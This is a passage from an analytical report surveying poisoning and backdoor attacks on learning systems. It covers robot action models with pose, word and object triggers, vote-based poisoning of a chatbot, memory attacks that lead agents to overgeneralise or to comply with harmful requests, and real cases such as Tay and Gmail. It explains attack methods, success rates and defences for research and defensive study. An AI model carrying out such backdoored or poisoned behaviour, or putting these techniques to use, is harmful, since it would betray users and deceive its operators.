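There is only weak evidence that these attacks work when the attacker knows less about the victim's model. In one test, the attacker prepared false records with a model trained on a single task, and the victim was a different model trained on several. The victim's score on the attacker's task fell from 1,380 to 1,115, but the scores varied by more than that from one episode to the next. In another test, on an image-based world model called DINO-WM, altering 15% of the data cut the success rate at a pushing task from 92% to 77%. All of these results come from simulation. It seems plausible that an attacker could get write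 access to a company's robot logs, but an outsider is unlikely to know the model's weights unless the company builds on a public model.

### Backdoors hidden in demonstrations

Many vision-language-action models don't plan with a world model, so attackers instead poison the examples of behaviour the models learn from, usually to plant a backdoor. *State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the arm's starting pose as the trigger, *!Imperio, smolVLA* (Bühler and Schutera, 2026) uses a word in the instruction, and *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses an object on the table. *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also uses an object, but plants the backdoor before the user receives the model.

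All four groups tested real arms:

| Study | What the attacker controls | Share poisoned | Real arm, trigger present | Real arm, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Fine-tuning data from the site, and the starting pose | 10% | Fails 90% to 98% of the time | Completes 79% to 97% of tasks (80% to 100% if unpoisoned) |
| Bühler and Schutera | A few shared demonstrations, and the instruction | About 1% | Completes 0% of tasks | Completes about 50% (the same if unpoisoned) |
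| Huang and colleagues | Demonstrations and the fine-tuning itself, and an object | About 1% | Completes the attacker's task 57.5% of the time | Completes 60% (62.5% if unpoisoned) |
| Zhou and colleagues | The base model before release, and an object | Not comparable | Completes about 5% of tasks | Completes 28% (29% if unpoisoned) |

In these experiments, the researchers corrupted the data or the model first and tested the finished robot afterwards, so these attacks are training-time poisoning. None of the experiments poisoned the logs of a robot that was learning on the job. But false demonstrations could also enter a working robot's logs, and if the robot retrained on them, that would be an online attack.

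Guo and colleagues use a robot arm's starting pose to trigger a backdoor. Their setting is the closest to learning on the job, because the attacker poisons recordings from the place where the robot will work. The attacker doesn't know the victim's model, so they use a substitute model to search for a pose that differs only slightly from the normal one. In the poisoned recordings, the arm starts in that pose and every movement is reversed. Reversed movements follow a pattern that the model can learn. When the researchers used random movements instead, the backdoor worked less often and normal performance also suffered.

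The experiments covered five models and five tasks on the SO-101, a cheap 3D-printable arm. On this arm, backdoors with visible triggers worked much less reliably than those triggered by the arm's pose. They failed to stop the task in roughly a quarter to two thirds of trials, probably because light and camera angle change how an object looks but don't affect joint angles. In simulation, where the light is constant, the pose had no clear advantage. The main comparison lacks a useful control, an unpoisoned arm that starts in the trigger pose.

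Guo and colleagues tried three defences. Compressing the camera images to half quality left the attack working 86% of the time, and removing up to 10% of the network's neurons left it above 90%. A method that directs the model's attention to meaningful parts of the image made almost no difference. Two of the three work on images, so they would be expected to miss a trigger in the joints. Moving the arm to a verified pose before each task seems more promising.

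The assumed attacker is a maintenance technician, who has good reason to reset an arm's joints. The technician could easily set the trigger pose but would also need access to the training data, or an accomplice who has it.

Bühler and Schutera used only three false recordings to make a robot's model respond to a trigger word. They added them to 320 recordings of an SO-101 arm placing a Lego brick on a square, then fine-tuned smolVLA, a small open model, on the full set. When an instruction contained the word, the arm moved to a fixed position and stayed there. It failed all 90 trials, wherever the word appeared. With a single false recording, the arm completed the task in 6.7% of trials, and its movements still looked plausible.

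The strange word caused part of this effect even without poisoning. The unpoisoned model completed about half of its tasks with a normal instruction but only 27.8% when the word was present. With the word present, one false recording lowered the success rate from 27.8% to 6.7%, which is still a large drop. The experiment was small, with one task, one model and one trigger word.

The researchers tested no defence. They argue that access is easy because hobbyists and laboratories share recordings through LeRobot, an open robotics platform. Its community collection had about 22,900 recordings, so 1% would be roughly 230 false ones, though nobody knows whether the same share would work at that scale. Anyone who watched a false recording would notice at once that the picture never moves. But the collection had 10.6 million frames, close to 100 hours of video at 30 frames a second, so someone would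 have to check the recordings deliberately.

Labeling recordings as successes or failures might also help. An arm that freezes has failed, so a system like Physical Intelligence's should mark the recording as an example of what not to do. This won't work if the attacker can submit the recording as a human demonstration or correction, because the system marks those as good.

Stopping a robot is much easier than making it do a different job. The backdoor by Huang and colleagues makes a robot arm ignore its instruction, pick up a particular object and put it on a plate. With 1% of the data poisoned, older methods could get simulated arms to approach the object, but the arms rarely finished the job. On one group of tasks, arms attacked with older methods completed the attacker's job in 7.6% and 14.8% of trials. With the new method, the arms completed it in 86.4% of trials, and the model still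 completed 95.2% of its normal tasks.

This attack requires more access than the simple data poisoning suggested by the "1%" in the paper's title. The attacker knows the victim's weights, uses them to optimise the look, size and position of the object, and runs the fine-tuning. Clean and poisoned recordings update separate sets of added weights during training, so that the many clean examples don't overwhelm the few poisoned ones. The success rate was 68.8% with the same optimised object but conventional training, and only 20.4% with the full training method but an ordinary object. Someone who only slipped a few recordings into a company's logs would probably do considerably worse than 86.4%.

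Huang and colleagues tested the attack on a real arm, using 200 clean and two poisoned demonstrations for each of four tasks. With the trigger object present, the arm completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials and failed its assigned task in 72. A contractor who adapts robots for customers would have the access this attack requires.

In simulation, compressing the camera images lowered the attacker's success rate from 86.4% to about 75%, and blurring them lowered it to about 73%. Further fine-tuning on clean data for 5,000 steps lowered it to 73.4%, but also lowered normal performance from 95.2% to 90.2%.

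### Why some backdoors survive clean fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on clean data often works against backdoors planted with older methods, but a newer attack can survive it. Zhou and colleagues planted backdoors in OpenVLA and then fine-tuned it as an ordinary user would. The success rate of the best older attack fell to 31.7%, while that of their own attack, INFUSE, was still 95.3%.

The difference is where the attacker puts the backdoor. Zhou and colleagues compared models before and after clean fine-tuning and found that the parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the action head, which turns the model's internal description of a scene into movements. This makes sense because a new job usually requires new movements more than a new way of seeing. INFUSE therefore trains the backdoor only into the parts that hardly change, and freezes the rest.

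Suppose an attacker plants a backdoor by changing weights by 0.01, and fine-tuning then shifts weights in the action head by 0.1 on average and weights in the vision part by 0.001 or less. Fine-tuning would overwrite the attacker's changes in the action head but leave them almost intact in the vision part. The user's clean recordings don't show the trigger, so the backdoor causes no errors on them for training to reduce, and fine-tuning erases it mostly as a side effect of changing the weights that hold it.

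An experiment supports this explanation. After clean fine-tuning, the attack scored 10.8% when the researchers put the backdoor only into the parts of the model that change a lot, 42.2% when they spread it over the whole model, and 95.3% when they used only the stable parts. The attack also scored 85.9% on π0.5, a model from Physical Intelligence.

These scores combine how far the trigger lowers success with how well the model works without it. The average score on a real Franka arm was 79.8%, which makes the effect look larger than it was in the trials. In the task of knocking over an object, the trigger cut the success rate from 45% for a normal model to 8% for the poisoned one. But the normal model's average success rate across the three real tasks was only 29%. The simulated results are stronger evidence of persistence because normal success rates there were above 90%.

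In simulation, the attack still scored 87% or higher after image compression, added noise, or resetting up to a fifth of the model's modules. Zhou and colleagues suggest that users could look for parts that change suspiciously little during fine-tuning. That may be difficult, since the same parts hardly change in a clean model.

The attacker must control the base model before its release, either as a dishonest publisher or by breaking into an honest publisher's account. An attacker who can only falsify a working robot's logs can't choose which weights hold the backdoor, so later clean data may be more likely to erase it. A backdoored base model is a particular problem for Physical Intelligence's training cycle, which restarts from the pre-trained model in every round. Restarting keeps errors from building up in the weights, but it also means that every round starts with the backdoor.

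## Can users corrupt a language model or agent that learns from them?

Few outsiders can get into a robot maker's logs, but anyone with an account can press a chatbot's thumbs-up button. If the developer trains on those votes, much as Cursor trains on programmers' reactions, every user has some influence on the weights that all users share. Some agents also keep written lessons from past work, and users can influence those lessons through the tasks they assign.

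In *The Dark Side of Human Feedback* (2024), Chen, Guo and colleagues mixed specially written user prompts into the data for this kind of training. With 1% of such prompts in the data, the model's answers became up to twice as toxic when a chosen word appeared. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors and hidden loyalties in AI, describes a simpler attack, in which people could get a chatbot to give biased answers, reward those answers with a thumbs-up, and gradually shift the model without breaking into any system.

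### How a vote can teach a false claim

Voting seems to give a user little power over a model, because other people's votes dilute the user's own and users can vote only on what the model has written. Many researchers have also thought that training on votes changes a model's tone and caution but not its knowledge.

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested these assumptions with an attacker who can only write prompts and vote. The attacker asks the model to pick at random between a true answer and a false one, then upvotes the false answer and downvotes the true one.

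The model has to give the false answer sometimes but not always. Suppose it does so with probability p. Under the policy gradient formula, an upvote for the false answer pushes the model towards it by an amount proportional to 1 − p, and a downvote for the true answer does so by an amount proportional to p. The average push per vote is therefore proportional to

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

This is 0.5 when p is 50%, but only about 0.02 when p is 1% or 99%. At 1%, the attacker hardly ever sees the false answer and so can't reward it. At 99%, the model has almost nothing left to learn. Ordering the model to repeat a false claim and then upvoting the result therefore changes very little, because the model was already going to obey the order.

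Models choose randomly enough for this purpose. In tests by Hillel and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the false answer 43% of the time. Two much smaller open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B, gave it 47% and 68% of the time.

The attacker also needs the effect to carry over from this odd prompt to ordinary questions. One version of the attack adds the ordinary question to the end of the prompt so that the model learns to connect the question with the false answer. Votes still give an attacker less precise control than altered rewards do in attacks on bandits. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) points out that votes and preferences are discrete, and that their effect on what the model learns is less direct and harder to predict.

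### Two hundred votes against a small model

Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B on 2,000 examples, of which 200 simulated the attacker's sessions. The other 1,800 came from a public collection of ordinary feedback. The training method was KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which learns from single upvotes and downvotes by reducing

loss = 1 − σ(fβ[log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) − z]).

Here f is +1 for an upvote and −1 for a downvote. π(y|x) and π₀(y|x) are the probabilities that the current model and the original model give answer y to prompt x. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, β is a constant, and z measures how far the model has drifted overall. Reducing the loss makes upvoted answers more likely than they were originally, and downvoted ones less likely. When training starts, the update has the same form as the policy gradient, so the calculation above applies.

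The false claim was that an invented creature, the "wag", lives in the African jungle. Afterwards, the researchers showed the model pairs of statements, one false and one true, and recorded how often it chose the false one.

| What the attacker could do | False statement chosen |
|---|---|
| No attack | 5% |
| Prompt and vote | 51% |
| Prompt and vote, with the ordinary question added | 65% |
| Write the training examples directly | 97% |

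Random guessing would choose the false statement half the time, so the 51% result suggests that the model became unsure about wags, and the 65% result suggests a moderate preference for the false claim. Both are still large increases from the 5% baseline after just 200 votes. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge stayed around 60%, so an operator who checked only general ability would have missed the change.

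In a second experiment, the false claims were plausible financial news, such as a sudden fall in the stock market. The model chose them 80.7% of the time after the attack, compared with 34% when its training included no false votes. The second figure is high because small models often make things up when asked about the markets. Hillel and colleagues argue that this makes the result conservative, since the attack has to overcome a noisy starting point. But the result seems at least as likely to overstate the attack's strength, because a model that already accepts a third of the false headlines needs a smaller change to reach a high rate.

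In the news experiment, the researchers also mixed 100 false votes with 10,000 ordinary ones, and the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of false votes and much less on their share of the data. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this is because the false votes all push the model in the same direction, while votes on unrelated subjects push it in other directions and so don't cancel them out. Honest votes on the same subject might cancel them out, but the experiment didn't include a crowd of users correcting the model's financial news.

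### Choosing a false answer and writing one

The attack was much weaker on open questions, which are what people usually ask a chatbot. When asked what a wag was without being given options, the model answered as it had before the attack, even in runs with 2,000 false votes among 5,000. In a preliminary run with 5,000 false votes among 10,000, it gave false answers 16% of the time. The poster for *LLM Hypnosis* gives lower rates for large amounts of data, 11% for invented creatures and 8% for false news. An attacker who could write the training examples directly got false answers to 93% of open questions, so the model could learn the claim, but votes were a poor way to teach it.

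Insecure code was an important exception. The researchers used votes to favour programs that don't check a website's security certificate, a flaw that lets an eavesdropper intercept the data. With only 200 false votes among 2,000, the model wrote this flaw into 60% of its answers to open programming requests. Hillel and colleagues think the attack worked better here because the model already knew both ways to write the program and only had to change its preference. To talk about wags, it had to learn something new and override what it already knew.

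If they are right, attackers will find it easier to bring out a model's existing bad habits than to teach it new facts. This is a concern for coding assistants because a user might well accept a flawed program that still works.

Developers' choice of training method can also make a large difference. Hillel and colleagues repeated the experiment with DPO (direct preference optimization), which compares a preferred answer with a rejected one. The effect was 11% on two-option questions and 5% on open ones. They call this comparable to KTO, but it is much weaker than the 65% in the main experiment. The DPO result shows that the problem isn't limited to KTO.

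A possible reason is that DPO's training objective depends only on the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. Suppose training lowers the preferred answer's probability from 1% to 0.9% and the rejected answer's from 50% to 5%. The ratio of preferred to rejected has risen about ninefold, which counts as progress under DPO, even though the model now gives the preferred answer less often.

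*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a similar pattern when 10% of the preference pairs were poisoned. Two models learned to prefer the attacker's answer on nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but this preference carried over only partly to their responses to new prompts. One model's score on a helpfulness test also rose by 18.3 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at that score would have seen an improvement.

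### Would this work on a large service?

Hillel and colleagues write that a single user can change a model for everyone. In their main experiment, that user would have cast a tenth of all the votes. Their most diluted test had one false vote for every hundred ordinary ones. On a service that trains on ten million votes, a hundred false votes would be one in 100,000. One person could easily cast a hundred votes in a day, so whether a single user could change the service's model depends on whether the number of false votes still matters more than their share at that scale.

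*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) gives some support for this. About 250 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, even though the larger models trained on up to 20 times as much clean data. The attacks targeted initial training, however, and taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. Ordinary text rarely contains the trigger, so nothing in the clean data contradicts what the poisoned examples teach, whereas a false claim about the stock market would have to compete with many true ones.

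*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that larger models can retain less of a planted bias. Its attack placed favourable comments in public discussions that then became part of the training data. After a further round of ordinary training, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the resulting bias, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights kept less than 15%. *DPOison-VL* (2026) poisoned 2% of the preference data for models that read images and found no consistent effect of size. A model with two billion weights was more vulnerable on one task, and one with eight billion was more vulnerable on another.

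None of these experiments repeats the voting attack on a large commercial model. Hillel and colleagues checked that GPT-5 would choose at random between two answers, but they didn't train it on the votes. The best evidence that votes can plant a claim therefore comes from models with seven billion weights, which are very small by late 2026 standards.

Outsiders also can't easily judge how well providers filter votes. Hillel and colleagues contacted major providers about the attack, and acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't evaluate. A simple filter could discard votes on prompts that tell the model which answers to choose between. But they found that several differently worded prompts worked at least as well as one, so matching a known wording wouldn't be enough. An attacker could also spread the votes over many accounts.

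Users can also change a model's weights just by sending it messages. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (2026) studies chatbots that update a small set of extra weights after each message, using only the user's own words as training data. Each message therefore changes the model that answers the next one. A user could choose a sequence of messages that gradually steers the model away from its safety training. The extra weights start from zero in each session, so this attack doesn't reach other users.

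### How an agent learns from its own notes

Many agents learn without changing any weights. They write down lessons from past tasks and read them again later. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Alone, Harmful Together*, describe the usual process, which has three steps:

1. Write. After a task, a language model reviews what the agent did and how it turned out, and condenses this into a reflection, a rule or a reusable skill.
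2. Retrieve. When a new task arrives, the software looks for stored lessons that seem relevant and adds them to the model's prompt.
3. Reuse. The model reads the lessons along with the task and acts on them.

A travel agent of this kind might miss a connection, write "allow two hours between flights", and follow that rule from then on.

Earlier attacks often needed write access to the agent's memory, or planted text that was plainly harmful. In three studies from 2026, the attacker can only give the agent tasks or talk to it, and the agent writes the harmful notes itself. This is difficult because four steps must all succeed. The agent must write the rule the attacker intended, retrieve it at the right moment and follow it, and following it must cause the intended harm. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds only 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time.

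### Good advice in the wrong place

An agent can learn a lesson that is correct for the task it came from but harmful elsewhere. *OEP* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits this. The attacker, an ordinary user, tells the agent about ten unusual cases, each with a method that suits it and a warning that using another method would be disastrous. When the agent reviews the conversation, it tends to turn these cases into a general rule.

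In one example, after reports of trips ruined by a hurricane and a blizzard, a travel agent learned to check the weather before every booking. It then checked the weather for an indoor business meeting, which wasted time and money. In another, a medical agent learned to favour the most dangerous possible diagnosis, and misdiagnosed a patient whose symptoms pointed to a milder disease.

Agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o wrongly applied such a rule in 59% of maths problems, 52% of medical questions and 72% of tasks that required software tools. The table shows how performance changed in agents that used LangChain, a software library for building agents, and in agents that used OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform.

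| Agent | Lessons in memory | Maths answers correct | Medical answers correct | Steps per tool task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain, GPT-4o | Ordinary | 92.9% | 85.7% | 1.2 |
| LangChain, GPT-4o | After the attack | 38.6% | 44.9% | 2.8 |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | Ordinary | 98.9% | 93.1% | 1.3 |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | After the attack | 28.6% | 69.4% | 3.1 |

The LangChain agent solved 90.6% of the maths problems with no memory at all, so poisoned lessons were far worse than none.

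Wang and colleagues suggest that more capable models are easier to attack this way because they are better at following the lessons they write. Consistent with this, the attack succeeded only about 30% of the time against GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o. But the newer GPT-5.4 lost less accuracy than GPT-4o on medical questions, and it ran in different software, so the evidence for a general rule is weak.

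The paper's title slightly overstates the lessons' accuracy by calling them "locally correct". Their methods may be correct, but the disasters they warn of are invented, and the attack depends mostly on those warnings. When the researchers removed the warnings and kept the correct solutions, the attack's success rate fell to between 10% and 18%. An agent that recorded only consequences it had observed itself would presumably be much harder to mislead.

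The attack also depends on the attacker's share of the batch of cases that the agent reviews. It had little effect when that share was small and was strongest when the attacker's cases made up the whole batch. In the voting experiment, by contrast, the number of false votes mattered more than their share. The difference is probably because the reviewing model reads the whole batch before it writes a rule, so ordinary cases can contradict a false rule, whereas votes on other subjects don't contradict a false claim. Once the agent had stored the rule, ordinary work did little to dislodge it, and the attack still succeeded in 72% of tool tasks after 50 more queries.

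Wang and colleagues tested several defences. A filter for malicious prompts made almost no difference. A second language model that checked inputs and memories for errors and harmful content reduced the attack's success rate on the maths problems from 59% to 40%. The same check cut the success rates of four older attacks to below 15%, because their notes contained something visibly wrong.

Two other defences targeted the agent's tendency to overgeneralise. In one, the agent looked for a wider range of cases before accepting a rule, which reduced the attack's success rate to between 27% and 46%, depending on the subject. In the other, several agents debated each lesson before storing it, which reduced the rate to between 21% and 31%. Storing the raw cases without summarising them didn't help much, since the attack still succeeded in 34% to 65% of tasks.

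The danger to other people depends on who shares the memory. Wang and colleagues assume that lessons from one user's conversation affect later sessions with everyone. If each user has a separate memory, the attacker mainly corrupts their own agent.

### Choosing the agent's tasks

The attacker in *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has a more ambitious goal and tries to plant a backdoor. In the paper's example, an auditing agent could leave suspicious transactions out of its reports whenever the trigger appeared.

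The agents in this study improve by practising on a set of tasks and recording what they learn as skills. The attacker can add tasks to that set but can't edit the skills. Each added task includes an instruction linking the trigger to the unwanted behaviour, and the repetition makes the agent more likely to write this link into a skill.

Most simple attempts failed, for different reasons. In one case, the agent followed the instruction during practice but didn't record it. In another, it wrote the instruction into a skill but didn't open that skill when the trigger appeared. In a third, it opened the skill but didn't follow the instruction. The researchers' method, BadEvolve, tests the attack on a copy of the agent, finds which step failed, and revises the tasks to fix it. It keeps a revision only if it helps, because a change that fixes one step often breaks another.

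BadEvolve succeeded 79.6% of the time on average with 20 poisoned tasks alongside 40 or 50 ordinary ones. The tests covered four systems that write skills and three sets of office and question-answering tasks, with success rates from 59.3% to 100%. Two simpler methods averaged 37.6% and 27.8%. Accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by only about one percentage point.

These figures are for attacks that add something unwanted, such as a malicious link, to an otherwise correct answer. Making the agent answer wrongly was harder, because skill-writing systems are designed to keep methods that work. On questions about Wikipedia tables, BadEvolve turned 80% of correct answers into wrong ones with the model Kimi-K2.5, and 54% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

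The attacker didn't need to know which model the victim used. When Lin and colleagues rehearsed the attack on a different model, it still succeeded 84.6% of the time on average across the four settings tested. But the attacker did need to know which skill-writing system the victim used and to have its ordinary practice tasks. The attacker also supplied roughly a third of all the tasks and set the official answers to the poisoned ones, including false answers when the aim was to cause errors. This level of control is plausible if a company collects practice tasks from public sources, but someone who just uses an agent at work may not get to decide which of its answers count as correct.

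Lin and colleagues leave defences to future work. The poisoned instructions have to describe the unwanted behaviour in some form, so careful readers of the tasks or the finished skills might notice them. Nobody has measured how often readers do.

### Harmless notes that add up

Checking each note separately may not be enough. Yan and colleagues built an attack, EvoBreak, in which every task and resulting lesson looks harmless alone, but the lessons together make the agent more willing to carry out a dangerous request it would normally refuse.

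The attacker can read the lessons the agent stores from the attacker's tasks, but can't edit them. After each task, a language model trained for the attack compares the lessons so far with what the dangerous request requires, and chooses another harmless task to fill a gap. Finally, it rewords the request to match the stored lessons and submits it in a new session, where the agent has no record of the earlier conversation but still has the lessons.

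EvoBreak succeeded 86% of the time on average against agents built on GPT-5-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, using two standard collections of harmful requests. The best competing method, which disguises the request in a single prompt, averaged 62%. The lessons therefore made a substantial difference, but these agents weren't very safe to begin with.

A further test supports the idea that the attacker's lessons work together. On one of the collections, the reworded request succeeded against the Llama agents 87% to 91% of the time when the lessons were in memory, but only 26% to 31% of the time without them. When the researchers deleted most of the lessons, the success rate stayed low, and it rose steeply only when the set was nearly complete. The attack was also somewhat less effective when the memory held more ordinary lessons.

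The attacker here wants the agent's help with something harmful, so giving each user a separate memory wouldn't prevent the attack. An auditor would have to consider what the stored lessons make possible in combination, and the number of combinations grows quickly. 100 lessons can form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

### Agents with bodies

None of these studies tested a robot. Lin and colleagues mention Voyager, an agent that builds a library of skills as it explores the video game Minecraft, but they didn't attack it. Hillel and colleagues tested only text and code, so it is unknown whether votes from robots' owners could steer a vision-language-action model in the same way.

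The results on stored lessons are most relevant to robots that use a language model to plan. Such a robot might write "take the long way round, the loading bay is slippery" after a wet morning and retrieve the note on a dry afternoon. It would write and retrieve notes much as a travel agent does, so the same overgeneralisation seems likely. But a bad note would affect only the language model's decisions, so it couldn't change any limits that separate software sets on the robot's speed and force.

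Parts of the attack would be harder to carry out against a robot. To fill most of a review batch, an attacker might have to stage incidents in front of it for much of a day. The attack by Wang and colleagues was effective because it used invented disasters, and an attacker would also have to get such stories into the robot's notes. A robot that takes spoken reports from staff might store one, but a robot that writes lessons only from its own sensor readings would not.

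However, a bad rule may be harder for a robot to unlearn, because the rule can keep the robot away from evidence that would correct it. An agent that checks the weather too often can still observe that its indoor meetings go ahead whatever the forecast, but a robot that avoids the loading bay gets no evidence that the floor has dried. Similarly, the delivery robot that switched corridors stopped getting readings from the one it had left.

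## Have such attacks happened outside research?

People have tried such attacks outside research. Spammers have flooded Gmail with false reports to skew its filter, and trolls set out to corrupt Microsoft's chatbot Tay on the day it launched. It is much harder to find a public case where outsiders demonstrably changed what a deployed system had learned.

| Case | Was the system learning in use? | Was the manipulation deliberate? | Did it change later behaviour? |
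|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Microsoft designed it to, but never explained how | Yes | Unproven |
| Gmail's spam filter, 2017–18 | Yes, partly from users' reports | Yes | Google hasn't disclosed this |
| VirusTotal, 2020 | Probably, through detectors that train on shared samples | Apparently | Unclear |
| Google Maps, 2020 | It kept updating its picture of traffic | Yes, as an art project | No sign of it |

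### Tay and the "repeat after me" command

On March 23, 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to talk like a 19-year-old American, on Twitter and two messaging apps. Engineers had trained it on anonymised public data and material by professional comedians, and they expected it to learn more from its conversations, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019). "The more you talk to her the smarter she gets," Microsoft researcher Kati London said before the launch, in an interview quoted in BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*. Within 16 hours Tay had posted more than 95,000 tweets, many racist or otherwise abusive, and Microsoft took it offline.

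Microsoft gave several explanations in two days. On the Thursday it told reporters, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate", which suggests that learning was the cause (quoted by Ingram, 2016, in Fortune). The same day, a spokesperson blamed users who had abused Tay's "commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. The next day Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, published *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), in which he described a coordinated attack on a vulnerability that the company had missed through a "critical oversight". He didn't identify the vulnerability or claim that the attack had changed what Tay had learned.

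The vulnerability was probably a command. If a user wrote "repeat after me", Tay would repeat whatever came next. BuzzFeed News found this pattern behind many of the most glaring tweets. In one exchange, Tay refused to make an antisemitic remark, and the user then got one by dictating it. Davi Ottenheimer argued in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* that trolls had exploited a built-in function and not taught Tay anything. (Ottenheimer called Tay "backdoored", but the trolls found the command rather than planting it, so it wasn't a backdoor in the usual sense.)

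Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed the timeline on the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016). Users of the message board 4chan started a thread about Tay at 11:00 on launch day and baited it more or less at random, without much effect. At about 16:50 a Twitter user happened on the command that let people dictate Tay's words, and five minutes later somebody posted instructions on 4chan. This is decent evidence against rapid learning, because hours of abuse had achieved little before then. It isn't conclusive, since a system that updates in batches could also show no change for hours.

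Thomas at first believed that the dictated text had entered Tay's language system and could be reused in other conversations, but withdrew the claim after searching for examples. The text seemed to appear only right after the command, and trolls then spread screenshots of it. Thomas also guessed that the command was a hand-written rule left over from development, partly because ALICE, an older open-source chatbot, had a similar rule. This evidence is circumstantial, as Thomas had no access to Tay's code.

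### Did Tay learn anything from the trolls?

Tay also posted some offensive tweets when nobody had used the command. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied with a sentence that linked Gervais to totalitarianism and called Hitler the inventor of atheism. IEEE Spectrum treats this as proof that Tay had absorbed the trolls' language and was repeating it unprompted. Thomas thought it looked like an ordinary mistake by a program that builds sentences from a large body of text and can wrongly relate words that often occur together. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) discusses another case, in which somebody asked whether the Holocaust had happened and Tay answered that it was made up.

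Answers like these could have come from at least three sources: the data Microsoft used before launch, something the user had written earlier in the same conversation, or what Tay had learned from other users since its release. Only the last would make the Tay case a successful online attack. Showing that would require asking Tay the same neutral questions before and after the trolls' campaign, from an account that had taken no part in it, and tracing any change in the answers to the trolls' messages.

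Nobody outside Microsoft can do this now. As New America points out, the company described its training material only as "public data", so outsiders can't check whether the offensive associations were there from the start. The surviving tweets are also a poor sample. Trolls picked the worst of more than 95,000, and Thomas noticed that their screenshots could leave out the message that prompted the reply.

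Despite this, Tay has become the standard example of poisoning a system that learns while in use. The NIST taxonomy and MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, both list it as a real-world poisoning attack. *Tay Poisoning*, PromptRiskDB's copy of the ATLAS entry, describes trolls using the "repeat after me" command to skew Tay's data, and Tay later repeating their language to innocent users. Thomas made essentially the same claim about the command skewing Tay's data, then dropped it for lack of evidence. It may still be true, since Microsoft built Tay to learn from users, but the public evidence shows only that people deliberately misused the chatbot and that it repeated what they dictated.

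An obscure hobby project is arguably a better example of lasting change. Thomas quotes a developer on the forum Hacker News whose chatbot turned racist a day or two after it went live. The developer traced the language in the logs to one vitriolic user, but left the bot running to see if it would recover. Some months later it was much less racist, though it still lapsed from time to time. This is what we would expect if later conversations gradually diluted the user's influence. But the account is anonymous and unverified, and the user may have been unpleasant without meaning to corrupt the bot. Anthony Garvan's 2014 chatbot Bot or Not? also learned from its conversations and ran into trouble after it became popular on Reddit, according to NDTV, though Garvan revealed this only after Tay's release.

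### False reports to Gmail

The evidence of intent is much better for Gmail, because the attackers had a clear commercial motive and Google could see what they did. Bursztein (2018), who led Google's anti-abuse research, describes in *Attacks against machine learning* how advanced spammer groups reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". Google counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

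A false report gives the filter a false label. Suppose a filter blocks emails that contain a certain link when more than half of the reports on them are for spam. If 900 of 1,000 reports are for spam, 800 false "not spam" reports are enough to unblock the emails, since 900/1,800 is exactly half. Gmail is far more complicated. It combines a reputation system, a large linear classifier, a deep network and other methods that Bursztein doesn't reveal, so spammers who skewed one part would still have to get past the rest. But they can file reports without breaking into anything, and Bursztein notes that black markets sell accounts in bulk.

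These false reports differ from evasion, the usual way to get a single email past a filter. Bursztein describes a spammer who noticed that Gmail displayed only the last of several copies of an attachment, and so filled an invisible first copy with the names of reputable websites. This could help that email but did not change the filter. Successful false reports would have changed it, which would have helped later emails too, including those from other spammers.

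It is unknown whether any of the four attempts succeeded. Bursztein calls them attempts and gives no figures for the filter's accuracy before or after. In the same article, Bursztein advises comparing each newly trained classifier with the previous one before release, which suggests that Google had a chance to catch the damage between updates. Google could also count only the attempts it noticed, and it might have missed a slower campaign from ordinary-looking accounts.

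Bursztein also reports that in 2017 a group of 4chan users left thousands of one-star reviews to push down the CNN app in Google's and Apple's app stores. Researchers have used similar fake ratings against simulated bandits, but an app store's ranking may follow a fixed formula. If it does, the false reviews change the app's score without changing how the system ranks apps, and deleting them repairs the damage.

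### Mutant files on VirusTotal

Security companies share suspicious files through VirusTotal, and many use such files to train or update their detectors. In 2020, researchers at McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files for money). According to the ATLAS entry, as copied by PromptRiskDB, somebody had taken a ransomware file, used a tool that rewrites a program's code to produce many variants, and uploaded them within a short time. The variants had the same compile time, and their code was 74% to 98% similar. Some didn't run but still counted as the same ransomware.

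The identical timestamps and the use of a special tool make an accident unlikely. It is less clear whether the uploads affected what detectors learned. A detector could label a broken variant as ransomware because it resembles the original, even if the detector has never trained on such files. Evidence that the uploads had corrupted a detector would be later mistakes on other files that it would previously have classified correctly.

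### A handcart full of phones

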